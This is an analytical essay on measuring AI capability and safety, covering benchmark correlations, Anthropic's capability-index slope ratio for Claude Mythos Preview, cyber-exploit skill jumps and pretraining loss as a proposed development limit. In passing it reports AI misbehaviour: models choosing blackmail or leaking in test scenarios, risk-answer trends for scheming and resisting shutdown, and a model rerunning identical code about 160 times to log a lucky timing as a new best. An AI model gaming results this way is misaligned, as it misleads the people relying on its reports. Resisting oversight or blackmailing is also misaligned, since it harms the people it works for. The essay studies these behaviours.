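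The Brier score is more useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model, whose accuracy stays roughly the same. Researchers could avoid much safetywashing by always testing safety methods on a fixed model. Ren and colleagues doubt that this norm would last, because later researchers have dropped similar controls. They recommend choosing tests that separate safety from capability by design, and reporting how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with capability.

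### What a high correlation can and can't show

Two tests can be highly correlated without measuring the same thing. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) looked for properties of 26 small models that predicted their average safety score, and found that vocabulary size was the clearest predictor, with a correlation of 0.67. A larger vocabulary is unlikely to make a model safe. The correlation seems more likely to arise because models from the same developer often share both a vocabulary and a style of safety training.

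The comparison with the SAT and ACT is also weaker than it looks, because correlations depend on how much the test-takers differ. Ren and colleagues tested models ranging from half a billion to well over a hundred billion parameters. If safety and capability had a linear relationship and a correlation of 0.8 across that range, the same relationship would produce a correlation of only about 0.55 among models with half the spread in capability. A safety benchmark could therefore track capability closely across all models and still help a company distinguish between the few it is considering.

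The high correlations for QuALITY and the science test GPQA are unsurprising, because both are question-answering tests. Researchers use them as material for experiments on supervision, for example to see whether a non-expert can get reliable answers from a more knowledgeable AI. These experiments measure how well the supervision works, which needn't follow the model's own accuracy. Ren and colleagues reply that existing evaluations of supervision methods don't separate the quality of supervision from the model's accuracy, and that much of the research ends up improving accuracy on mathematics and question-answering.

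A safety property may also really improve with capability. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is safer in that respect, whether the improvement came from safety research or a bigger training run. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, found that models better at following instructions generally behaved more safely, even after the researchers excluded runs where the agent failed at the task. Stronger models still weren't reliably safe, especially open-weight ones facing users who tried to steer them into harm.

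Ren and colleagues largely accept this point. If a benchmark captures a real safety property and correlates with capability, they expect the problem to shrink as models improve, so they think safety researchers should work on problems that will remain. This is the main advice of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post accompanying the paper. They add that total risk may rise anyway, because the same improvements give models more knowledge of weapons. Their argument about where to spend research effort is a good one, but a hospital choosing a model can still learn something from its truthfulness score, even though the score correlates with capability.

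### How much depends on the sample

Ren and colleagues write that their analysis generally doesn't change markedly when they use base models. This holds for ETHICS and TruthfulQA, whose correlations with general capability were both about 0.70 among base models. But the correlation for ambiguous BBQ questions was +0.31 among base models and −0.37 among chat models. The correlation for refusing direct harmful requests was −0.66 among base models and −0.18 among chat models, which is unsurprising because chat training teaches models to refuse.

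The samples were also small. With 26 independent models, two unrelated scores can have a correlation as large as 0.39 in either direction by chance, and a measured correlation of 0.8 has a confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.9. Eight of the 26 chat models came from a single family, Qwen-1.5, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The strong correlations are too large to be chance, but for many of the weak ones, the true correlation could be zero or moderate.

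A later audit of tests for AI agents shows how much a correlation can depend on which models are sampled. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) at first saw a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour in records of other agents' actions and declining harmful tasks. The correlation between the two was −0.64 among seven models but +0.02 among 18. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

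The same researchers measured how often models chose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. More capable models tended to do so more often, and the correlation between capability and safety was −0.44 across 21 models. When newer models were added, the correlation was −0.16 across 40 models, but the margin of error is wide enough that it may not have changed.

### Whether newer safety tests separate from capability

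Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of the benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same safety concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The findings held separately for models released before and after October 2024, so they aren't limited to the generation that Ren and colleagues studied. Recent commercial releases often report accuracy on BBQ as their only measure of bias, but this score correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

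Desai and colleagues found that the way benchmarks are scored may also cause such correlations. Benchmarks on which a language model judges free-form answers tended to correlate with one another, whatever they were supposed to measure. Once the researchers accounted for this, being designed to measure the same concept no longer predicted a higher correlation. Scoring format may explain part of the 2024 result, since most of Ren and colleagues' capability benchmarks are multiple-choice, as are ETHICS and the main version of TruthfulQA. When models had to write their own answers to TruthfulQA, the correlation between truthfulness and capability fell from 0.81 to 0.33. But it was 0.73 when answers also had to be informative, and MT-Bench correlated strongly despite using free-form answers, so format can't be the whole explanation.

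Some safety tests measure something other than capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates what a model believes from what it says under pressure to lie. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with factual accuracy and at −0.60 with honesty. Scores on a truthfulness test that combines knowledge with honesty could therefore rise while honesty falls.

Wang and colleagues found that models' scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, predicted their resistance to jailbreaks. The correlation was 0.72 after adjusting for capability, but with only 19 models the plausible range was 0.17 to 0.97. Capability had almost no correlation with jailbreak resistance among the original models. Both tests measure willingness to help with harm, so their agreement supports conclusions about that willingness but not about safety in general.

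Replacing these tests with one overall safety score would hide differences between aspects of safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted factor models to the results of 134 AI models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47 percent of the variance and fitted poorly. Three factors, which the researchers named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77 percent. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated.

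Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that look suspicious were at opposite ends of the strictness factor. A model that refuses everything would score 100 on the first and 0 on the second, and a model that refuses nothing would have the reverse scores, so both would average 50. Desai and colleagues also found that models good at one of these tasks tended to be bad at the other.

The need for more than one factor is more certain than the names of the three. All four benchmarks in the strictness group use language models as judges. The two in the contextual harm group are scored by checking answers for set phrases, and the two in the truthfulness group use other automatic scorers. Given what Desai and colleagues found about scoring, the benchmarks may group together partly because they are scored in similar ways. Differences in scoring can't easily explain the trade-off within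 the strictness group, though, because its four benchmarks use similar judges.

### How different risks change with scale

An average over several risks can also hide differences in how they respond to scale. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 base models on three collections of text, using between 10^18 and 10^20 arithmetic operations for each. They began with the usual assumption that error falls as a power of training compute F:

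error = αF^(−β)

Here α is the starting level and β the rate of improvement. The ratio between the errors on two tests is then

ratio = γF^(Δβ)

where γ is the ratio of the two starting levels and Δβ is the difference between the two rates. If β is 0.10 for one test and 0.05 for another, a hundredfold increase in compute reduces both errors but widens the ratio between them by 26 percent.

Held and colleagues studied risk using questions that Anthropic had generated with a language model. They sorted the questions into five groups and recorded the probability that each model gave to the risky answer. That probability rose with scale for self-improvement, influence and self-replication. For scheming, it changed by between −0.06 and +0.02 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, depending on the training text. For incorrigibility, which means resisting shutdown or oversight, it fell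 by 0.03 to 0.39 points.

Ren and colleagues used one correlation to summarise how capability related to scores on a set of Anthropic's questions about advanced AI risk. For base models it was −0.61, meaning that more capable models tended to give riskier answers. The separate trends suggest that a single figure like this may not apply to every kind of risk.

The changes were very small. Nearly all the probabilities lay between 49 and 53 percent, so even the largest models barely preferred one answer to the other. Held and colleagues also chose the groups themselves, and other groupings might produce different trends. For example, they counted a desire for real-world deployment as self-improvement. Their models were trained with far less compute than leading models and had no chat training, so the models' answers mostly reflect which statements the training text made likely. Held and colleagues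 leave the effects of later training to future work.

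## Claude Mythos Preview and the slope of a capability index

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model so good at breaking into software that the company offered it only to selected organisations, which would use it to fix security flaws in important programs. Anthropic also had to judge whether the model had crossed a separate threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. This threshold concerns a feedback loop in which AI models help build better models, which then help even more.

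Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives two ways to cross the threshold. AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could dramatically speed up progress, for example by doubling its pace. To assess the second, Anthropic measured how fast its AECI had been rising. The index rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the run-up to Mythos Preview as it had before, depending on how Anthropic divided the data. The company still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

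Anthropic saw the slope mainly as a way to rule out acceleration caused by AI help. If its models are not improving faster than before, AI help is probably not speeding up their development. If they are improving faster, someone still has to find out why, because extra staff or computing power could have the same effect. AI help could in principle offset a slowdown from some other cause and leave the slope unchanged, but in that case there would be no runaway progress yet.

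### Fitting two lines

Anthropic calculated the AECI by fitting Epoch AI's formula to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Only a few models and benchmarks link the public results to the internal ones, so AECI and ECI numbers are not directly comparable.

To get a trend, Anthropic took the highest AECI that each Claude model reached at any setting, and kept only the models that set a new record. It then chose a breakpoint and fitted one straight line to the records before it and another to those after it:

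slope ratio = (AECI points per year after the break) / (AECI points per year before it)

Anthropic tried three breakpoints, at the three models before Mythos Preview. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes for two of them:

| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

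The choice of breakpoint barely changes the slope before the break, but it does change the slope after it. One choice puts the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one just under the doubling that Anthropic's policy mentions, and the other puts it at more than twice that.

### One model after the break

When the break is at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only model after it. Anthropic announced the two models 61 days apart. At the later slope of 67.4 points a year, the score rises about 11 points in that time, compared with fewer than 3 on the earlier trend. A one-point change in Mythos Preview's score therefore changes the later slope by 6 points a year, and its ratio to the earlier slope by nearly 0.4. Anthropic later published a 95 percent interval for the model's score that runs from about 3 points below its estimate to about 4 above. That uncertainty alone would let the ratio range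 from about 3.3 to 5.8.

The ratio also depends on the announcement date. If Anthropic had announced the same model on 7 June, the rise would have taken twice as long and the ratio would have been about 2.1. Moving the break back to Opus 4.5 also lowers the ratio, because it spreads the jump over a longer period.

Even the size of the jump is unclear. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads the scores off Anthropic's plot as roughly 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. That 8-point rise would make the ratio about 3. The difference may arise because the fitted line needn't pass through Opus 4.6's own score.

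A more basic problem is that a single point above a line may mean either that progress has become faster or that one model was unusually good and the old pace will continue from a higher level. A two-piece line fit of this kind gives a steeper slope in either case. Epoch AI compares eight curves when it looks for acceleration, including one that allows a sudden shift in level as well as a change in slope. It also prepares the data in four ways, one of which prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. With only one model after the break, though, no choice of curve could have distinguished a jump in level from a change in slope. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the new trend would continue.

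### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic recalculated the AECI 100 times, each time with a random 80 percent of the benchmarks, and used the spread of the results as its error bars. These are probably too narrow, because any two recalculations share most of their benchmarks and so differ less than results from two separate sets of benchmarks would. For a plain average of independent tests, the spread across such recalculations is half the usual standard error. If roughly the same holds here, Mythos Preview's interval should extend about 5 points down and 8 points up. Anthropic later put the model 5.8 points above the old trend, so the lead would be close to the margin of error. But some errors would affect all Claude models alike and cancel out of the comparison.

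The company also tested the slope ratio by removing whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. It reports that these tests confirmed the ratio's "relative stability", but writes in its conclusion that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. Both can be true if the trend always bent upward, but by widely differing amounts.

Anthropic also ran a check that came close to being a null comparison, refitting the index at each past release date using only the data available then. If earlier models had also looked like breaks in the trend at release but later turned out to be ordinary, one more apparent break would mean little. This is the right check for a method that looks for a bend at the end of a line, but Anthropic gives no results from it.

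Anthropic worried most about its choice of benchmarks. It used the ones its staff already track and acknowledged that a different, equally reasonable set could make Mythos Preview look more or less exceptional. Refitting the index on random subsamples of the benchmarks can't reveal this problem, because if three quarters of the benchmarks test programming, about three quarters of a typical random subsample will too.

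Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 a few weeks later, it calculated the model's AECI from 11 evaluations instead of the 25 it had used for earlier launches. The older models' scores shifted slightly as well. One statistician had been using the AECI to predict METR's time horizons. In *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, the prediction for Mythos Preview falls from 40.3 to 33.8 hours, although the model had not changed.

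The first AECI plot also contained a mistake. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that Anthropic had assigned the score of 130 to the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the first. Anthropic fixed this in its next system card. The mistake changed only the scale, so it would have affected every score and slope but not the ratio between the slopes.

### Why Anthropic did not credit AI

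Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused the bend. The most direct evidence, in its view, came from interviews with the people behind the gains it could identify, who said they had made their advances without much help from the models of the time. Anthropic withheld the details because they would reveal research methods, but outside reviewers received more information than the public did.

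Anthropic also pointed out that any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the slope could not show how much Mythos Preview itself would speed up research. This is correct, and it limits the index's value as a safeguard, because if a model greatly accelerated research, the index would not show the effect until the model's successors were ready for testing.

The third reason was a calculation. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic expected a much smaller effect on overall progress, below a doubling, because research also needs computing power. It estimated that a doubling would take a productivity gain about ten times as large, or roughly 40-fold. If progress speeds up by a factor of u^ε when productivity rises by a factor of u, this estimate implies that ε is about 0.19 and that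 a fourfold productivity gain speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.3.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that a real fourfold gain would speed up progress about 1.75 times, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. That makes ε about 0.40, so a gain of less than sixfold would be enough to double the rate of progress. The two estimates put Anthropic at very different distances from its threshold.

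Greenblatt also doubts the fourfold figure, as does the writer Benjamin Todd. It came from an informal poll in the company's chat system, with 130 responses from people who chose to answer, and METR has found that programmers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cites Greenblatt's own estimate of 1.6, which Todd thinks would speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that better measurements would be hard but feasible, and could change minds on both sides.

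Finally, Anthropic followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that this check was one-sided because it started from claims of success. It could lower the estimate of those contributions but was unlikely to find any that people had overlooked.

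The decision rested mainly on Anthropic staff's experience with the model, not on any of this. They had used it extensively in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, particularly senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer reached this judgement by talking to employees and observing their work. In one example of the model's limits, a user asked it to make a program run faster. After finishing, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky timing, and recorded an outlier as a new best result.

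The evidence was mixed. Of 18 people in another internal survey, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. In an outside test, the model rediscovered four of the five main insights behind an unpublished machine-learning project, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. Anthropic said it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

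The slope ratio therefore had little influence on the outcome. Although its upper value was far above a doubling, Anthropic set it aside because of interviews and staff experience. That may have been the right decision, but readers outside the company could check very little of the evidence it was based on.

### Anthropic's trend and the industry's trend

Some outside analysts thought Mythos Preview was not above trend. Todd reports an estimate of about 161 on the public ECI, which would put the model on the industry's trend. Todd's best guess was that the two indices weight skills differently, with more programming and agentic work in the AECI and more advanced mathematics at the top of the ECI.

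A reader commenting on Todd's essay offered a simpler explanation. Epoch AI had not published a score for Mythos Preview, and the estimate of 161 was Anthropic's AECI result converted to the public scale. The same measurement thus looked exceptional against Anthropic's trend for earlier Claude models but ordinary against the converted chart's trend for the best models from every company.

Both comparisons can be right if Anthropic had been behind. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at 156 on the public index and an OpenAI model from early March at 160. A Claude model at around 161 in April would be a large jump for Anthropic but a small one for the industry. Todd adds that correcting Anthropic's scaling mistake would lower the estimate a little, bringing it even closer to the industry trend.

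Anthropic's own trend is the relevant one for a question about research inside the company. But catching up is different from accelerating. Todd also notes that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it is much larger. A company can make one unusually large model without being able to repeat that increase in size every two months.

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A comment under *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.7. Anthropic fitted a line to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above this line, within the usual range, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. On the public index, Opus 4.7 scored 157, one point more than Opus 4.6.

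This shows that Anthropic had not suddenly become better at making every kind of model. It doesn't show whether Mythos Preview sped up later research, because Opus 4.7 was nearly finished before Mythos Preview could have contributed much. The slope ratio counts only record-setting models, so Opus 4.7 had no effect on it, and any number of ordinary models could follow an exceptional one without lowering it.

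### The jump in cyber skills

Anthropic restricted the model because of its skill at cyberattacks. An attacker needs both vulnerability discovery, which means finding a weakness in a program, and exploit development, which means turning a known weakness into a way to crash the program or take control of it.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) builds a separate index, the Cyber-ECI, from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit development. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

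An earlier analysis, *How good is Mythos?*, had rated Mythos Preview level with GPT-5.5 and at most a few weeks ahead of trend in cyber skills. Epoch AI attributes disagreements like this to two causes. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic released to its partners. Both models also had nearly perfect scores on many older benchmarks, so those tests could not separate them. The gap became clear only with harder benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which shows that even an index limited to one field depends on which tests it includes.

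General indices differed in how much of the jump they showed. The lead of 5.8 AECI points equals about 5 months of progress at 13.6 points a year. That is well inside the Cyber-ECI's interval, so the AECI did not noticeably dilute the jump. However, the AECI trend covers only Claude models, while the Cyber-ECI trend covers the industry. The jump nearly disappeared on the converted public index, which has the same industry baseline as the Cyber-ECI.

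Neither general index could show which skill had jumped. Later system cards make this clearer, because Anthropic ran the same test on several models. Each model received a set of crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser and tried, in 250 attempts, to turn them into exploits that ran its own code. Anthropic switched off some of the browser's defences for the test, and its own safeguards too. The AECI scores below come from two separate fits, so only the models within each pair are directly comparable:

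| Model | AECI | Attempts producing a full exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | 8.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 158.3 | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 52.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 88.4% |

The first two models are less than 3 points apart on the AECI, or two to three months of progress at the old pace, but one produced eight times as many exploits as the other. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are tied on the AECI, within its margin of error, but differ greatly in the Firefox test, which is an example of hidden change. Anyone who used the AECI to decide which models needed strict cyber safeguards would have treated these two alike.

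The Firefox percentages overstate the range of bugs the models can exploit. Anthropic found that nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes in the first run of the test used the same two bugs. Without those bugs, it still did better than older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

General ability also explains part of the improvement. Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, yet the model's success rate was six times that of Opus 4.8. The rising general index was a useful warning that cyber skills might be rising too, but it could not predict that Mythos 5 would be so much better than Opus 5.

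The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is mostly in exploit development. In a test where models must find a weakness in open-source software and then exploit it, Opus 5 made some progress on 79.4 percent of targets and Mythos 5 on 80 percent, but Opus 5 took full control of the program's execution on only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found the two about equally capable of attacking small simulated networks.

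The evidence that Mythos Preview was a leap in vulnerability discovery is weaker. Epoch AI found no benchmark of that skill hard enough to separate the best models. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for weaknesses, and more searching finds more bugs even with an older model. In curl, a heavily tested program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in discovery was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which bugs matter. The 7-month figure is therefore best read as a result about exploit development.

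### A step rather than a bend

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, the second record-setting model needed to estimate the slope, on 9 June 2026. It scored an AECI of 161.3, compared with 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview on the same scale. The rise of 2.4 points in 63 days works out to about 14 points a year, almost exactly the old pace. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had moved the trend line up without making it steeper, and that this was inconsistent with gains that compound from one model to the next.

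The new score is good evidence against the highest ratio from April. At 4.3 times the old pace, Mythos 5 should have scored about 169, well above its 95 percent interval of 157.3 to 165.4. At 1.86 times the old pace, it should have scored about 163, which is inside the interval. So the data favour a single step but don't rule out the smaller acceleration.

METR tested an early version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with roughly on-trend progress, but said the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It had the same problem earlier with an early version of Mythos Preview. That model's 50 percent time horizon was above 16 hours, but METR could not measure accurately how far above, because few tasks in its time-horizon tests take a person more than 16 hours and the longest takes 30. The AECI had closely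 predicted METR's earlier results, but those tasks could not test its prediction of 40 hours for Mythos Preview.

The next two AECI scores hardly changed. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5, the first Opus model above the old trend, a score of 162.1. This was nominally a record, but the difference from Mythos 5 was well within the error, and Anthropic left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation. Claude Mythos 5.1 then scored 162.0, with an interval of 158.2 to 169.0. All of these models stayed above the old trend, which makes it less likely that Mythos Preview's original lead was a fluke.

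A flat index could mean that progress had slowed, or that the benchmarks could no longer separate the best models. The last interval is some evidence for the second explanation. It extends 7 points above the estimate but only 4 below, as one would expect when a model scores nearly perfectly on many tests.

### The threshold in November 2026

By then, other evidence pointed toward acceleration. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it was seeing early signs of acceleration. It repeated this in the system card for Mythos 5.1, but concluded that AI had not caused a sustained doubling.

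METR reached a different assessment on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI help with research probably caused most of the increase, and it criticised the August report for understating the acceleration. Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

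METR's estimate is close to 1.86, the lowest of the AECI's ratios. That ratio came from putting the break at Opus 4.5, which was released just after METR's comparison period ended. The agreement may be a coincidence. Anthropic calculated the ratio from only two models after the break, and the index then rose by less than a point between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, whereas two months at twice the old pace would have added more than 4 points. AI has also improved most on well-specified tasks, so a doubling there doesn't necessarily mean that the pace of all research doubled.

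The two assessments also need not conflict about causes. In April, Anthropic credited people with the advances behind a single model. METR described progress up to October, and by then staff had been working with Mythos Preview and its successors for months. The index could not have identified the causes in either month.

On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if a company either observes the acceleration or expects it, and Anthropic cited its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not what it had observed from current ones. The AECI had correctly placed Mythos Preview well above Anthropic's earlier trend, but it could measure only existing models, and by November the decision depended largely on future ones.

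## Pretraining loss as a proposed limit on AI development

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a different number for deciding when AI development should wait for safety research to catch up: pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's losses back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's losses in return. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Both work for companies that such limits would bind.

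Their exchange is part of a wider debate about "pacing the frontier", a phrase from an open letter signed by over 1,000 employees of leading AI developers. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project uses the phrase to mean controlling when developers build AIs above a given level of capability, which requires a way to measure capability.

### What loss measures

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks such as writing code or solving science problems, and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Loss measures only the first stage. Researchers show the pretrained model some text it has not seen, record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the logarithms over all N tokens:

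loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

A better predictor has a lower loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so Pachocki also calls the loss "log-perplexity". A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, which is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures loss on unseen parts of its own codebase. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 0.761. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

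Loss has several advantages over a capability index. No model gets a perfect score, so developers can use the same test for years, whereas Anthropic had to drop more than half of its evaluations when it calculated the AECI of Claude Opus 4.8. Developers can measure loss before RL begins, which matters if that stage carries its own risks. Loss may also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* that models with losses below 0.8 brought major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics.

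Loss is also a better measure than the count of training operations that lawmakers already use. California and New York define frontier models partly by whether their training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer, including some that advanced the frontier, because better algorithms now achieve more with the same computing power. Unlike a count of operations, loss falls when algorithms improve. But both measures emphasize pretraining, and Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that developers were turning to other ways of improving their models.

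### What crossing a limit would require

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would choose a measure they can track across companies and set a first limit on it. They would also agree in advance on a milestone that safety researchers must reach before anyone may exceed that limit, and each later limit would have its own milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before answering and look for signs of misbehaviour. He expects today's monitors and tests to become less reliable as models improve. He also wants developers to agree on how to test these more capable models, and how to challenge the safety arguments for them, by the time anyone first uses them.

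He has not named a limit, but he expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI may reach that range soon, since an unreleased model from November was already at 0.732. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.732 to 0.70 would take OpenAI about two and a half months at the later pace, or nearly a year and a half at the earlier one. The later slope is based on less than a year of models, so it could change as quickly as the AECI's did.

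In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that Pachocki doesn't say who would judge whether a company had complied with the limit. When critics raised problems with the details, defenders replied that the idea wasn't yet a specific proposal.

### The gains that loss misses

The first drawback Kaplan identifies is that pretraining loss cannot measure improvements from RL. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account by 机器之心, gives the figures from his charts. "Claude 3.6" is the usual nickname for the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

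| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two companies' losses are on different scales because each company uses its own data and units. Comparisons within one company are still meaningful. The three Claude models came out over eight months, during which the AECI rose by 10.5 points and the loss did not change. That is about 16 points a year, roughly Anthropic's normal pace at the time. Between GPT-4o and o3, the AECI rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to RL.

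A limit of 0.89 on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher on the AECI. Pretraining loss therefore ranks the two models in the wrong order. Kaplan draws the same conclusion, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Pretraining loss is by definition measured before RL, so it cannot reflect how much RL a model later receives. If a company makes two versions of one pretrained model, one with a little RL and one with a great deal, both have exactly the same pretraining loss, and measuring it more precisely would not distinguish them.

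Improvements in loss and capability have also sped up at different times, so a given drop in loss doesn't seem to correspond to a fixed gain in capability. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score grows almost twice as fast from April 2024, around the time developers began to rely more on RL. OpenAI's loss barely changed in that period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it was nearly the same for GPT-4 and for GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In 2026 the loss began to fall seven times as fast, without a matching acceleration in the ECI.

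Pachocki anticipated part of this objection. He lists advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his idea, and they are one reason the limits would also use other measurements. One can also defend loss as a measure of what a model could become. OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length but had not done the same for GPT-4.5, which might well have outperformed o3 with the same RL. A company can add RL to a finished base model at any time, so it is reasonable to want a limit that applies earlier.

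Anthropic's recent figures are also more favorable to loss. For seven of its models from June to November 2026, three unreleased, ranking by loss gives the same order as ranking by AECI except for one pair. That pair's AECI scores differ by only 1.6 points, well within the usual margin of error. However, both measures improved over those months, and a shared trend can produce this kind of agreement by itself.

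In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on pretraining loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured the loss of the base model behind each, and fitted a linear equation that predicts a model's ECI from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year overall for the best open-weight models. About 52 percent of the progress would therefore have continued under a cap, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent.

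Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if his result holds for the leading companies' models, which he considers far from certain. The real slowdown could be smaller, because companies would move people and computing power into RL. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for RL alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, a cap would delay AI development much less than Ivanov's figure suggests.

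### Turning a measure into a target

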